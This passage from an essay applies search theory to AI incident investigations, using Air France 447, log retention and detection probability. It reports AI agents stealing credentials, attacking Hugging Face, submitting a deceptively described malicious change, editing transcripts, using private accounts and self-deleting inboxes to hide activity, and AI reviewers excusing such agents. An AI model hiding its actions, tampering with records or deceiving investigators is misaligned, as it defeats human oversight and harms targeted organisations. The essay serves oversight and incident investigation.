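The missed probabilities add up to 0.38, so d for the whole hypothesis is 0.62. The later use of stolen credentials was one of the less likely possibilities before the search, but because the investigators did not look for it, it is now the most likely explanation of any copying they missed. The METR and Redwood review likewise has a d of zero for any harm that began after its cut-off date of July 13.

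### The search for Air France 447

Air France flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The aircraft had been transmitting its position every ten minutes. From the last reported position and the lack of a later report, the French air accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of that point, a circle of more than 17,000 square kilometres, much of it over mountainous seabed. Aircraft and ships searched the surface for almost six days before they found any debris or bodies, which by then were 38 nautical miles north of the last known position.

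The underwater search began with listening for the beacons on the two flight recorders. Each beacon was designed to send out sound pulses for about 30 to 40 days after contact with water. From June 10 to July 10, two ships towed US Navy hydrophones (underwater microphones) through the area, with help from a French nuclear submarine and a research ship. They heard no beacon. The BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012) explains that officials then graded how reliably each square had been searched, "assuming that the ULBs [underwater locator beacons] would work". The hydrophone search was graded very good in every square it had covered.

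In August 2009 a ship searched an area south of the last known position that the hydrophones had not covered. It used side-looking sonar, which makes an image of the seabed from echoes, and found nothing. Oceanographers then estimated the crash site by tracing the drift of bodies and debris backward. They recommended searching a rectangle to the north-west that they believed had a 95% chance of containing the wreck. Ships searched it and some neighbouring areas with sonar in April and May 2010 but did not find the wreck. They also lost several days to a false alarm after the French Navy reported possible beacon signals in the submarine's recordings. The signals did not come from the aircraft, which was 40 nautical miles away.

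In July 2010 the BEA asked Stone and three other analysts to review everything and draw a new probability map. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes their method. The analysts represented the possible crash sites by 75,000 points inside the circle, drawn from a mixture of three distributions. The first, weighted 35%, treated every place in the circle as equally likely. The second, also weighted 35%, came from nine earlier accidents in which pilots had lost control at cruising altitude. All nine aircraft had come down within 20 nautical miles of where the trouble started. The third was a backward drift calculation, weighted only 30% because the ocean currents were uncertain.

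The analysts then went through the failed searches in order. For each point, they estimated the probability that a search would have missed a wreck there and multiplied the point's weight by that probability. They rescaled the weights to add up to 1. This is the same calculation as for systems A and B, with 75,000 places instead of two.

The surface search gave them the most trouble. Coast Guard tables for spotting a four-man raft provided a miss probability, q, for each point. But on those figures the crews would probably have found something within six days, and the analysts suspected that the search had gone wrong in some way they did not know about. They judged that there was a 70% chance that it had been useless for most of that time, and therefore used this miss probability instead:

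1 − d = 0.7 + 0.3q

Even where the tables suggested that the crews would almost certainly have found the debris, the analysts now gave the search a detection probability, d, of at most 0.3.

The analysts estimated a 90% chance that the hydrophones would hear a working beacon within 1,730 metres of the ship's track. They allowed no sensor more than 90%, because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had proved optimistic in past searches. Each of the two beacons had an 80% chance of surviving the crash. If they survived independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 92%. If they always survived or failed together, it was 90% of 80%, or 72%. The analysts gave the second case three times the weight of the first, which put the overall chance of hearing a beacon at 77%.

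They gave both sonar searches a d of 0.9 within the areas covered. They had some direct evidence for this figure, because the sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed. The hydrophone teams had also tested their equipment on site and found that it worked, but they could not test the beacons, which were lying on the ocean floor with the wreck.

Stone's *In Search of Air France Flight 447* (INFORMS, 2011) says that data from past crashes made a failure of both beacons look very unlikely. The analysts still had doubts, so they drew a second map that assumed neither beacon had worked. *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2019) reports that the underwater searches had a combined detection probability of 0.58 with the 0.77 figure, but only 0.29 if the beacons had failed. The second map showed a high probability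 of wreckage near the centre of the circle, where the hydrophones had passed but no sonar had been.

The BEA published the study in January 2011 and started the next sonar search from the centre of the circle, skipping the areas sonar had already covered. The search began on March 25. On April 2, analysts noticed a cluster of echoes, and photographs taken the next day showed an engine, part of a wing and landing gear. The wreck was 3,900 metres down and only about 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position.

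In June 2009 the hydrophones came within roughly 2,000 metres of the beacon that was later recovered, close enough in theory for an operator to hear it. Nobody knows for certain why no operator did. Stone and colleagues report that the recovered beacon produced no signal even with a fully charged battery, and infer that the crash had disabled both beacons. The BEA is more cautious. It describes the beacon's signal with a new battery as not normal, calls a test two years after the crash inconclusive, and notes that the second beacon was never found. No one can check whether the hydrophones picked up a faint signal, because the teams did not record the raw sound.

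The analysts believe that the failure to plan the 2010 search in this way delayed the discovery by up to a year. In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, the statistician Alan Welsh (2014) doubts that anyone can tell in hindsight whether the same method, applied to what the earlier searchers believed, would have led them to a different place. Welsh points out that the final searchers would not have found the wreck if they had assumed that the hydrophones had already cleared the area, so the credit belongs to the people who used the method well.

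I would not treat one successful search as proof of the method, but the paper's figures show why the doubts about the beacons were reasonable.

If the beacons survived or failed together and the wreck lay in the hydrophones' path, there was a 20% chance that the hydrophones would miss it because the beacons were dead, and an 8% chance that they would miss it even though the beacons were working. So if the wreck was there and the hydrophones missed it, the probability that the beacons were dead was about 71%. The analysts later wrote that they should have calculated beacon failure and location jointly, which would have produced a single map that accounted for the possibility of dead beacons.

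In an AI incident, the beacon corresponds to any signal that investigators expect the harm to produce, such as an alert from a security tool. Investigators can confirm that their system receives alerts and still not know whether the compromised server was sending any.

### Several searches together

Organisations often mention several investigations. If the searches are independent, three are much better than one, as readers naturally assume. A search that detects the harm with probability d misses it with probability 1 − d, and the probability that all the searches miss it is the product of their miss probabilities. Three independent searches with d = 0.7 all miss the harm with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. From a prior of 0.30, three null results lower the probability of harm to about 0.01.

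A common failure is a single cause that makes several searches miss the same harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance of one, for example because all three teams rely on a log that was switched off on the server in question. The probability that every search misses the harm is then:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027 = 0.124

Together, the three searches now miss about 12.4% of harms, and the probability that harm occurred even though none of them found any is about 0.05 instead of 0.01. If harm did occur and all three teams missed it, the probability that the common failure was responsible is about 0.8.

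More searches of the same kind hardly help. However many teams read the same log, they will miss at least 10% of harms, and the posterior cannot fall below 0.04. The organisation has two better options, as these illustrative figures show:

| What the organisation does after three null results | Harms missed | Posterior from a prior of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 12.4% | 0.051 |
| Adds a fourth search of the same log, with d = 0.7 | 10.7% | 0.044 |
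| Adds a search of unrelated records, with d = 0.5 | 6.2% | 0.026 |
| Checks the log and cuts the chance of a common failure to 1% | 3.7% | 0.016 |

The fourth search has a higher d than the search of unrelated records, but it reduces the probability of harm much less. Checking that the log was working helps most here, even though it doesn't involve searching further for harm.

A reader can look for failures that investigations share by asking what each one depended on. The METR and Redwood investigators worked from transcripts that OpenAI gave them, so if a transcript was missing from OpenAI's records, both groups would have missed whatever it contained. Hugging Face's logs came from different machines under a different company's control. Agreement between those logs and OpenAI's transcripts is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two groups that read the same transcripts.

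The 10% in the example is an assumption, and a real figure is hard to estimate because a shared failure is usually one nobody has thought of. For the surface search, Stone and colleagues chose 70% because the search's lack of success was surprising. Investigators can reason the same way when other evidence makes it very likely that there was something to find. If they know that an agent spent hours on a server, and three searches of that server's log show no activity, they should suspect that the log is unreliable.

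### Where the analogy fails

Everyone knew that Air France 447 had crashed, so the probabilities on the search map always added up to 1. The U.S. Coast Guard advises planners who have searched thoroughly without success to consider that they may be looking in the wrong place. After an AI incident, there may also be no harm to find, so investigators need to consider that possibility as well as the possibility of harm in places they have not searched.

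Wreckage also stays where it is, so the sonar results for a stretch of seabed were still good a year later. A survivor on a raft, however, can drift into an area after the search aircraft has left it, and a flight pattern designed for a stationary object may cover quite different water from what the crew intended. Agents can likewise enter a system after staff have checked it, so a null result should be reported with the date of the search.

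Unlike wreckage, an agent may also try to avoid detection. In the example of systems A and B, d was 0.54 because 60% of the probability lay in A, the system that investigators searched well. If an agent knew that staff monitored A closely and it therefore used B nine times out of ten, the same search would have a d of only 0.09. Investigators who base their probabilities on the behaviour of careless agents will therefore overestimate d for careful ones.

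Search theory is less useful here. Stone's 1975 book deals almost entirely with stationary objects. *Optimal Search for Moving Targets* (Stone, Royset and Washburn, 2016) extends the theory to moving ones, but covers targets that try to avoid detection only briefly, in its final chapter. INFORMS mentions computer network intrusions as a possible application, but expects that researchers would have to add to the theory.

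Unlike the seabed, which could not alter the sonar images, an agent with enough access may be able to change the logs that investigators rely on.

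## What the records contain, and how long they are kept

Investigators can miss a harm in the logs even if nobody has tampered with them. The system may never have recorded the harmful act, or the organisation may have deleted the record before anyone looked for it. It is easier to estimate d by breaking it into four questions, each of which assumes that the answer to the one before was yes:

- Did some system record the act?
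- Did the organisation still have the record when the investigation began?
- Did the investigators examine it?
- Did they recognise what it showed?

The detection probability is the product of the four:

d = P(recorded) × P(kept) × P(examined) × P(recognised)

Suppose these are 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.7. Their product is only about 0.48, so the search misses more than half of the harms even though each value is fairly high. A reader who started with a 0.30 probability of harm would still put it at about 0.18 after hearing that investigators found nothing. As before, the values in worked examples are illustrative unless a source is named.

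| Part | Value | d if this part were perfect | Can investigators still improve it after the incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.80 | 0.60 | No, unless another system also recorded the act |
| Kept | 0.90 | 0.53 | No, but they can stop further deletion |
| Examined | 0.95 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Recognised | 0.70 | 0.68 | Yes |

After an incident, the easiest improvement is usually a second review, which takes some staff or computing time. If the second reviewer catches 70% of what the first one missed, the last part rises from 0.7 to 0.91 and d rises to 0.62. Reading the 5% of records that nobody had examined is also easy, but it raises d only to 0.50.

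d cannot exceed the coverage, which is the share of the relevant activity that the available records contain, however carefully people read them. The coverage is the product of the first two parts, here 0.72, so even a perfect review would leave the reader at 0.11. Only decisions made before the incident, such as switching on a log or keeping it for longer, can raise the coverage.

### Altered, read and copied files

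The four parts also explain why investigators can establish that someone altered a file more easily than that someone read it.

| What the agent did | Recorded | Kept | Examined | Recognised | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered a file | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Read a file | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

An altered file is its own record of the change, so the first value is 1. Investigators can compare the file with a clean copy or, if they have none, check it against a saved hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents and that changes if the contents do. Software can check every file this way. Investigators must then tell unauthorised changes from legitimate ones.

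Many systems don't log reads, and an access log entry may look normal if the agent used a real employee's credentials. When the log expires, investigators lose the evidence of what was read, but months later they can still check whether data was changed if a clean copy survives.

Copying usually leaves only a partial record, because network logs often show how much data was transferred but not what it was. According to IBM's *Identifying exfiltrated data part 1*, responders can often work out how an intruder got in, how they moved between systems and how much data they took, but usually not what the data was. IBM sells incident response services, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty, but the point follows from how most network logs work. A company that knows 40 gigabytes left its servers may be unable to tell customers whether their files were taken.

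Alterations can be hard to find. An agent may change a file and change it back before anyone compares it with a clean copy. Databases that change every minute have no fixed clean version to compare against, so investigators have to rely on the log of changes.

### When the right log is missing

A log of which emails had been read was key to discovering a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. A hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the credentials that open mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major cyber incidents, reported in 2024 that the group had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

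The State Department was the first victim to notice, in June 2023. Its staff had written an alert that used a log of which mail items someone had opened. Microsoft gave that log only to customers who paid for a premium licence. A customer on a cheaper licence could have searched every log it had, found nothing and honestly reported no evidence that anyone had read its mail. Its d for that harm was close to zero. Microsoft later gave more customers access to the log at no extra cost and extended standard retention from 90 to 180 days.

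In its own investigation, Microsoft could not establish how the group had obtained the key. The company said that because of its retention policies, it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft.

Logs can also be lost by accident. In September 2024, a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring software stopped some of its machines from uploading log data. For more than two weeks, customers of several cloud products received incomplete security logs, including records of who had signed in. Microsoft said the cause was not a security incident. But a customer who later searched those weeks for a suspicious login could have mistaken a gap in the log for a quiet period. Investigators can check for such gaps by comparing the number of entries per hour with a normal week, which takes minutes and doesn't require reading the entries.

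### How long organisations keep logs

US federal agencies used to have unusually demanding rules on retention. A 2021 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), M-21-31, required them to keep logs for 30 months, according to *M-26-14*, a guide from Splunk, which sells logging software. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) rescinded the rule on May 22, 2026, with immediate effect. OMB explained that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

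Under the new rule, agencies must keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Staff have to move or prepare retrievable logs before they can search them, which probably makes people less likely to examine records of older events. The rule does not cover national security systems.

Suppose an agent copied files from an agency at some unknown time in the past 18 months, with every month equally likely. Under the old rule, the agency would still have the relevant logs. An agency that keeps logs for only the required year has a two-in-three chance of still having the relevant ones, which lowers d by a third before anyone reads them.

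OMB also grades agencies on how much of a system their logs cover. At level 1, an agency must list at least 70% of the system's equipment and software in a central inventory and have the required logs for at least 50% of what it lists. An agency can meet both requirements with logs for only 35% of the system. The same calculation gives minimums of 81% at level 3 and 90% at level 4, the highest level.

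The deadlines depend on when the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published its technical guidance. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) gives the date as August 20, 2026. Agencies have until December 18, 2026 to reach level 1 and until July 6, 2027 to reach level 3. Many agencies will do better than the minimum, and they are supposed to give priority to their most valuable systems. But readers can infer little about d from a truthful statement that an agency meets the federal logging standard unless the statement also gives the level.

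CISA's guidance is more directly useful for estimating d. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports that the guidance includes a checklist for testing whether logs are usable in practice, with questions about how timely and detailed they are. Private companies can use the guidance too.

Short retention can limit even an investigation that finds a great deal. Blackpanda, an incident response company, describes a case at an outsourcing firm in Vietnam where investigators traced deletions of the firm's security rules and watchlists to the accounts of two of its own security analysts. But the firm's logs went back only to the last quarter of 2025, and earlier records could not be recovered. If the firm had announced that it found no sign of earlier deletions, the statement would have been true but no evidence that there were none, because its search of the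 logs had a d of zero for that period.

Outsiders sometimes step in to stop further loss of records. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August 2026 to preserve all its records of the breach. Such a demand protects existing records but cannot restore any the company has already deleted.

### How often simulated attacks leave a log

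Organisations rarely know what share of attacks their systems record, because they don't know about the attacks they missed. Simulated attacks avoid this problem because the testers know what they did. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) summarises the results of more than 338 million simulated attacks that the security company Picus ran in its customers' systems between January and June 2026. Logs captured 58% of them, up from 54% the year before. Only 14% set off an alert, the same share as in 2025.

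Someone who only waits for alerts therefore has a d of about 0.14 for an average simulated attack, while someone who reads all the logs could reach 0.58 at best. If the prior probability of harm is 0.30, receiving no alert lowers it to 0.27, and finding nothing in a perfect reading of the logs lowers it to 0.15. The press may report both results as "no evidence", although the second is much stronger evidence against harm.

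Picus sells the testing that produced these figures and recommends that companies test their defences continuously, so it benefits if the gaps look large. Its customers are also not a random sample of organisations. They may be more careful than average, since they pay for testing, or they may have come to Picus because they had problems. The figures are a reasonable starting point for an organisation that has measured nothing itself, but they don't replace its own test.

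The 58% applies to a single simulated attack, while a real intrusion involves many actions. If an agent takes ten actions and each has an independent 58% chance of appearing in a log, the chance that at least one does is over 99.9%. Investigators are therefore quite likely to learn that somebody broke in, but the chance that the logs show the one action that copied the customer files is still 58%. This may be one reason organisations so often confirm an intrusion and then report no evidence that the intruder took data. The chances may not be independent, though, because a server with its logging switched off would record none of the ten actions.

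### METR's coverage check

AI agents can leave better records than human intruders, since a transcript may contain an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and share them with investigators on request. It notes that public incident databases usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning or browser history.

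Investigators may have only some of the transcripts from an incident. In their review of the OpenAI incident for METR and Redwood, Wijk and colleagues measured how complete their transcripts were by checking them against a copy of the message board that the agents had used. Some agent must have written each message, so they could pick messages at random and see whether the transcripts contained the agent that wrote each one.

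At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. A more detailed search by OpenAI found the writers of six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some matches the search had missed, it estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

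OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. It had chosen these with a much simpler search, for any agent in the test that had used the main message board between July 7 and July 13. The investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages, and an AI model searched the transcripts for the source of each one. It found the exact action that wrote 93 of the messages. For six more it found the agent responsible but not the action, and it could not trace the last one.

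The six partial matches helped show what the transcripts were missing. Some agents posted messages after their transcripts ended, in one case about three and a half hours after. Another agent's transcript lost a stretch of activity when its isolated workspace was reset, and the agent later mentioned messages it did not remember sending in its reasoning. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it. A separate calculation suggested that resets had erased 3–4% of these agents' activity.

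With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 95% to nearly 100% if there are 99 matches, and about 86% to 97% if there are 93. The conclusions are consistent with these ranges, but they also depend on an AI model having matched the messages correctly.

The improvement in coverage made finding nothing much stronger evidence against harm. Suppose a reader starts with a 0.30 probability of some harm, and reviewers would recognise it in any transcript that contained it. Finding nothing lowers the probability to 0.23 if the transcripts cover 30% of the activity, but to 0.04 if they cover 90%. Without the check, the investigators could have reported "no evidence of harm" at either level of coverage. OpenAI had chosen the smaller set of transcripts by looking for intrusion, which might have made it seem more relevant than the larger one.

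The 90% figure still covers activity on only one message board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would have had no messages in the sample, and OpenAI's search for the larger set would not have picked out its transcript, so the check could not have revealed that the agent was missing. Agents also communicated in other places, including an outside file-sharing service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the same internal software store. The investigators thought this was consistent with what they had seen, but they did not examine the estimate carefully.

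Other organisations could easily copy the method, which doesn't require finding any harmful acts. A company could take 100 random connections from its firewall's log and check how many also appear in the logs of the servers they reached. If 40 are missing, the server logs record roughly 60% of such connections.

### What Asymmetric Security could not recover

Investigators with only public records usually cannot run such a check. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, spent 48 hours in late September 2026 examining reports that OpenAI agents had targeted Australian government sites and other organisations between March and September. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes what the company found. The agents seem to have begun with ordinary research tasks, such as collecting health statistics. When they could not reach a page directly, they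 had public web services open it for them. At least one of these services publishes a report on the pages it opens, so outsiders could see part of what the agents did.

Some of the agents' methods left records "erased or inaccessible". The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) gives two examples. Agents opened private accounts with a website analysis service, which concealed their searches. They also created temporary email inboxes, one of which was set to delete itself after 48 hours. The private searches may still exist on the analysis service's servers, but Asymmetric could not examine them. The contents of the self-deleting inbox are probably gone.

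Majid and colleagues found that agents had reached test versions of several organisations' websites, and that some of these returned data. As far as the team knows, all of that data was public, but it says it cannot use public information alone to rule out access to sensitive data. A day earlier, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that they had "so far identified no instances in these datasets" of agents obtaining non-public information. The datasets were reports from one of the web services and a Portuguese web archive. The two conclusions are compatible, but their agreement adds little evidence because both groups drew on these two sources and would have missed whatever the agents did through private accounts.

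Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents meant to hide anything. Their intent matters for estimating what the erased records contained. Suppose public records cover 90% of everything the agents did. If the gaps are random, the records also cover 90% of any harmful actions. If the agents switched to private accounts for half of their riskier actions, the records cover at most 50% of those, even though overall coverage is still 90%. Anyone who uses coverage to estimate d should therefore ask whether harmful activity was more likely than ordinary activity to go unrecorded.

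Asymmetric's findings need some caution. Smalley (2026) notes in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that no outside experts had confirmed them at the time, and Asymmetric gains publicity from such reports. OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed so far was routine research. The targeted organisations may be able to settle some of the questions from their own server logs, if they kept them. A site that keeps logs for six months would already have lost most of its March logs by the time Asymmetric began.

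### Records the agents could change

In the OpenAI incident, agents had altered parts of some transcripts. By July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the message board for investigators, the agents also had administrator access to the system that stored it. Every part of d that depends on these records therefore also depends on whether they are intact.

Wijk and colleagues found only small and obvious alterations, and no cases of intermediate severity. They argue that if agents had attempted large-scale tampering that left no trace, some intermediate cases should have turned up, because they think the gap between such tampering and what they found is large.

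This is also an argument from a null result, so it depends on a detection probability, which is the chance that investigators would have seen intermediate cases if large-scale tampering had taken place. That chance was probably fairly high for the week they studied, because the agents improved their methods step by step and shared the results on the board. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were also trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, so they had little reason to hide their experiments from a later investigation. With a prior of 0.05 for large-scale tampering and a detection probability of 0.8, the absence of intermediate cases lowers the probability of large-scale tampering to about 0.01.

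The argument is weaker if the reviewers could have missed intermediate cases. Wijk and colleagues say that their automated scan missed several known instances of tampering, and that they did not search the message board thoroughly for claims of success. The argument also assumes gradual progress. An agent that gains administrator access may be able to alter records it could not touch before in a single step, leaving no half-successful attempts behind. If that possibility lowers the chance of seeing intermediate cases to 0.3, finding none reduces the probability of tampering only from 0.05 to just under 0.04. The investigators did not have the transcripts of the agents that gained this access, and say they cannot rule out that agents changed the board's contents on July 19.

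The coverage check provides better evidence against some kinds of tampering. If agents had deleted large parts of their transcripts, many messages on the board would have had no matching action, but the search found the exact action for 93 out of 100. An agent could have avoided detection only by making matching changes to its transcript and the board. The check would not detect falsified actions that never produced a message, such as a command run on one of Hugging Face's servers. Investigators could check those by comparing the transcripts with Hugging Face's own logs.

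## How often reviewers miss what the records show

Investigators can miss harm that the records show, even when the records are complete and untampered. Recall, the last of the four parts of d, is the share of the real cases in the examined records that a review finds. The worked example in the previous section used a recall of 0.7 without evidence. Investigators can instead measure recall by testing a review on known cases or by comparing two reviews of the same records. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative unless they come with a source.

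### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, somebody plants known cases in the records, and the reviewers search without knowing which ones they are. Suppose a company plants 20 transcripts in which an agent copies private data, and its reviewers find 17. Their estimated recall is 17/20, or 85%.

A test with 20 cases is small, so the estimate needs an interval around it. These intervals use the Wilson method, a standard one for proportions:

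| Planted | Found | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 100 | 85 | 85% | 77% to 91% |
| 400 | 340 | 85% | 81% to 88% |

The value of planting more cases depends on the other parts of d. If the records are complete and the reviewers read all of them, d equals recall. A reader who starts with a 0.30 probability of harm then ends at 0.13 if recall is 64%, but at 0.02 if it is 95%. In the earlier example, the chance that the records contained the harmful act and that someone examined them was only 0.68. The same two recall values then give 0.19 and 0.13, so a larger test would not help the reader much.

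If the reviewers find every planted case, the rule of three applies to their misses. After 20 finds out of 20, the miss rate could still be as high as about 15%. To support a claim of 99% recall, a company has to plant about 300 cases, and its reviewers have to find them all.

The main weakness of a seeded test is that planted cases may be easier to find than real ones. Suppose the reviewers find 28 of 30 obvious cases and 3 of 10 subtle ones. Their overall score is 31 out of 40, or 78%. But if four in five real cases would be subtle, their recall for real cases is only about 43%:

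0.2 × 0.93 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.43

A company should report recall separately for each kind of case. It should also have someone other than the search's designers write the planted cases, because designers who never thought of a kind of harm will neither search for it nor plant it. Basing cases on real incidents also helps. Reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, so the result is best treated as an upper limit on recall.

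### Anthropic's missing transcripts

Where somebody plants the cases also matters, as Anthropic's review of its own tests illustrates. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, says the company began reviewing transcripts on July 23, 2026. A week later, Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,006 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company wanted to disclose incidents quickly and relied on AI agents to search the transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the missed set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

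The fourth incident was in transcripts that Anthropic's review had left out. Even if Anthropic had planted hundreds of cases among the 141,006 runs it reviewed and found every one, the test would not have revealed the omission. A seeded test can detect selection mistakes only if the cases are planted in the whole archive before anyone selects what to read.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found all four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity". That wording does not indicate how many less severe cases it found.

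The scan found all four known incidents, which served as an accidental seeded test. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. The incidents were also similar, since all of them happened in tests built by the same outside partner and involved the same mistaken internet connection. Anthropic already knew about all four when it ran the wider scan, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar fifth would have been.

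The recall of a two-stage scan is the product of the recall of each stage. If the first stage flags 95% of the transcripts that contain an incident and Claude recognises 90% of those, the scan finds about 86%. A company that tests only the second stage will overestimate the recall of the whole scan.

Random sampling is a poor way to check whether the first stage misses rare harms. If people read 300 randomly chosen transcripts from the roughly 472 million that it did not flag and found no harm, the rule of three would put the upper limit on harmful transcripts at 1%, or about 4.7 million. Planted cases are much more informative, because testers don't have to wait for a rare event to turn up in their sample.

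### Comparing two reviews

Investigators can also estimate recall without planting anything. Two teams review the same records separately, then compare their lists. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some of the fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

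Suppose team A finds 12 incidents, team B finds 10, and 6 incidents are on both lists. Team A found 6 of B's 10, so its recall is about 60%. If its 12 incidents are 60% of all incidents, the total is 20. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different incidents. They probably missed about 4, which makes their combined recall about 80%.

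With counts this small, the formula tends to overestimate the total, and it cannot be used at all if the lists have nothing in common, because it would divide by zero. The usual correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

estimated total = (13 × 11 / 7) − 1 = 19.4

The correction is small in this case, much smaller than the uncertainty. The standard error is about 3, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from the 16 incidents already found to about 25.

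The formula assumes that an incident one team missed is no harder for the other team to find. In practice, some incidents are hard for everyone to find. If there were really 40 incidents, and 20 of them were too subtle for either team to recognise, the teams could still find 12 and 10 of the other 20, with 6 in common, and estimate a total of 20.

The error can be large even when both teams have some chance of finding the subtle cases. Suppose each team finds 90% of the 20 obvious incidents and 20% of the 20 subtle ones. On average, each finds 22 incidents, and 17 of these are on both lists. The estimated total is 22 × 22 / 17, or about 28. The two lists contain 27 different incidents, so the teams would conclude that they had missed one or two, when they had missed 13. When two reviews tend to miss the same incidents, the estimate is too low, so it is safest to read it as a minimum.

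The estimate can also be too high if the two searches look for different things. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues two sets of transcripts, about 285 in the first and 1,196 in the second, with only roughly 180 in common. The formula would give a total of nearly 1,900, which would mean the investigators lacked 600 relevant transcripts, but their coverage check had shown that very few agents were missing. The different search terms probably explain the small overlap, since about 100 transcripts in the smaller set did not match the search for the board.

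Capture–recapture also can't show how much harm reviewers missed when neither team finds any. There is nothing to compare, and the corrected formula gives a total of zero however poor the reviews were. The teams can instead compare their lists of lesser events in the same records, such as attempts to open files without permission. If their combined recall for such attempts is 80%, that is a reasonable starting point for their recall of successful copying, provided successful copying would be at least as easy to recognise.

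Anthropic's July review found three incidents, and its wider scan found the same three and one more. The formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, all of which have been found. This is very weak evidence that there was no fifth, because Anthropic ran both searches, relied on AI for both, and already knew about the incidents when it ran the second.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems now do much of the reading in large investigations because there is too much text for people to read. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the METR and Redwood investigation were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (pieces of text usually a bit shorter than a word). One person reading at an ordinary speed would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens. Three investigators reading ten hours a day during their six days at OpenAI could together have read one such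 transcript and part of another.

Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed further agents. These AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the messages and reasoning were hard to understand without a lot of context, and the AI analysts' reports often did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators had to defer substantially to the AI analysts.

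Several errors were caught, some only after a while. One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data when making an early version of a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Overlooking data lowers recall, while invented findings are false alarms, which take up time but are less dangerous if somebody checks them before publication.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that described the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message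 board had approved the change.

Here the AI analyst found the right passage but failed to convey its meaning. If the question had been whether agents tried to deceive Hugging Face, a summary like this could have led to a false finding of "no evidence". The second opinion made things worse. Two AI analysts with the same tendencies are likely to excuse the same behaviour. Running both therefore adds much less to d than two independent reviews would, and a capture–recapture estimate based on their lists would be too low.

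The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately deceived them either. It was one of the two models that took part in the attack, and they thought reading the transcripts might make it more inclined to side with the other agents. They noticed no specific case of it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have detected one. This is therefore weak evidence that the model was honest, and the investigators did not claim it was stronger.

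Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they also say that an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. For d, the relevant comparison is between AI analysts that read everything imperfectly and people who read a little of it well. If the evidence of some harm were in a single transcript, people who read 1% of the transcripts with 95% recall would have a d of about 0.01, while an AI review of all of them with 60% recall would have a d of 0.60.

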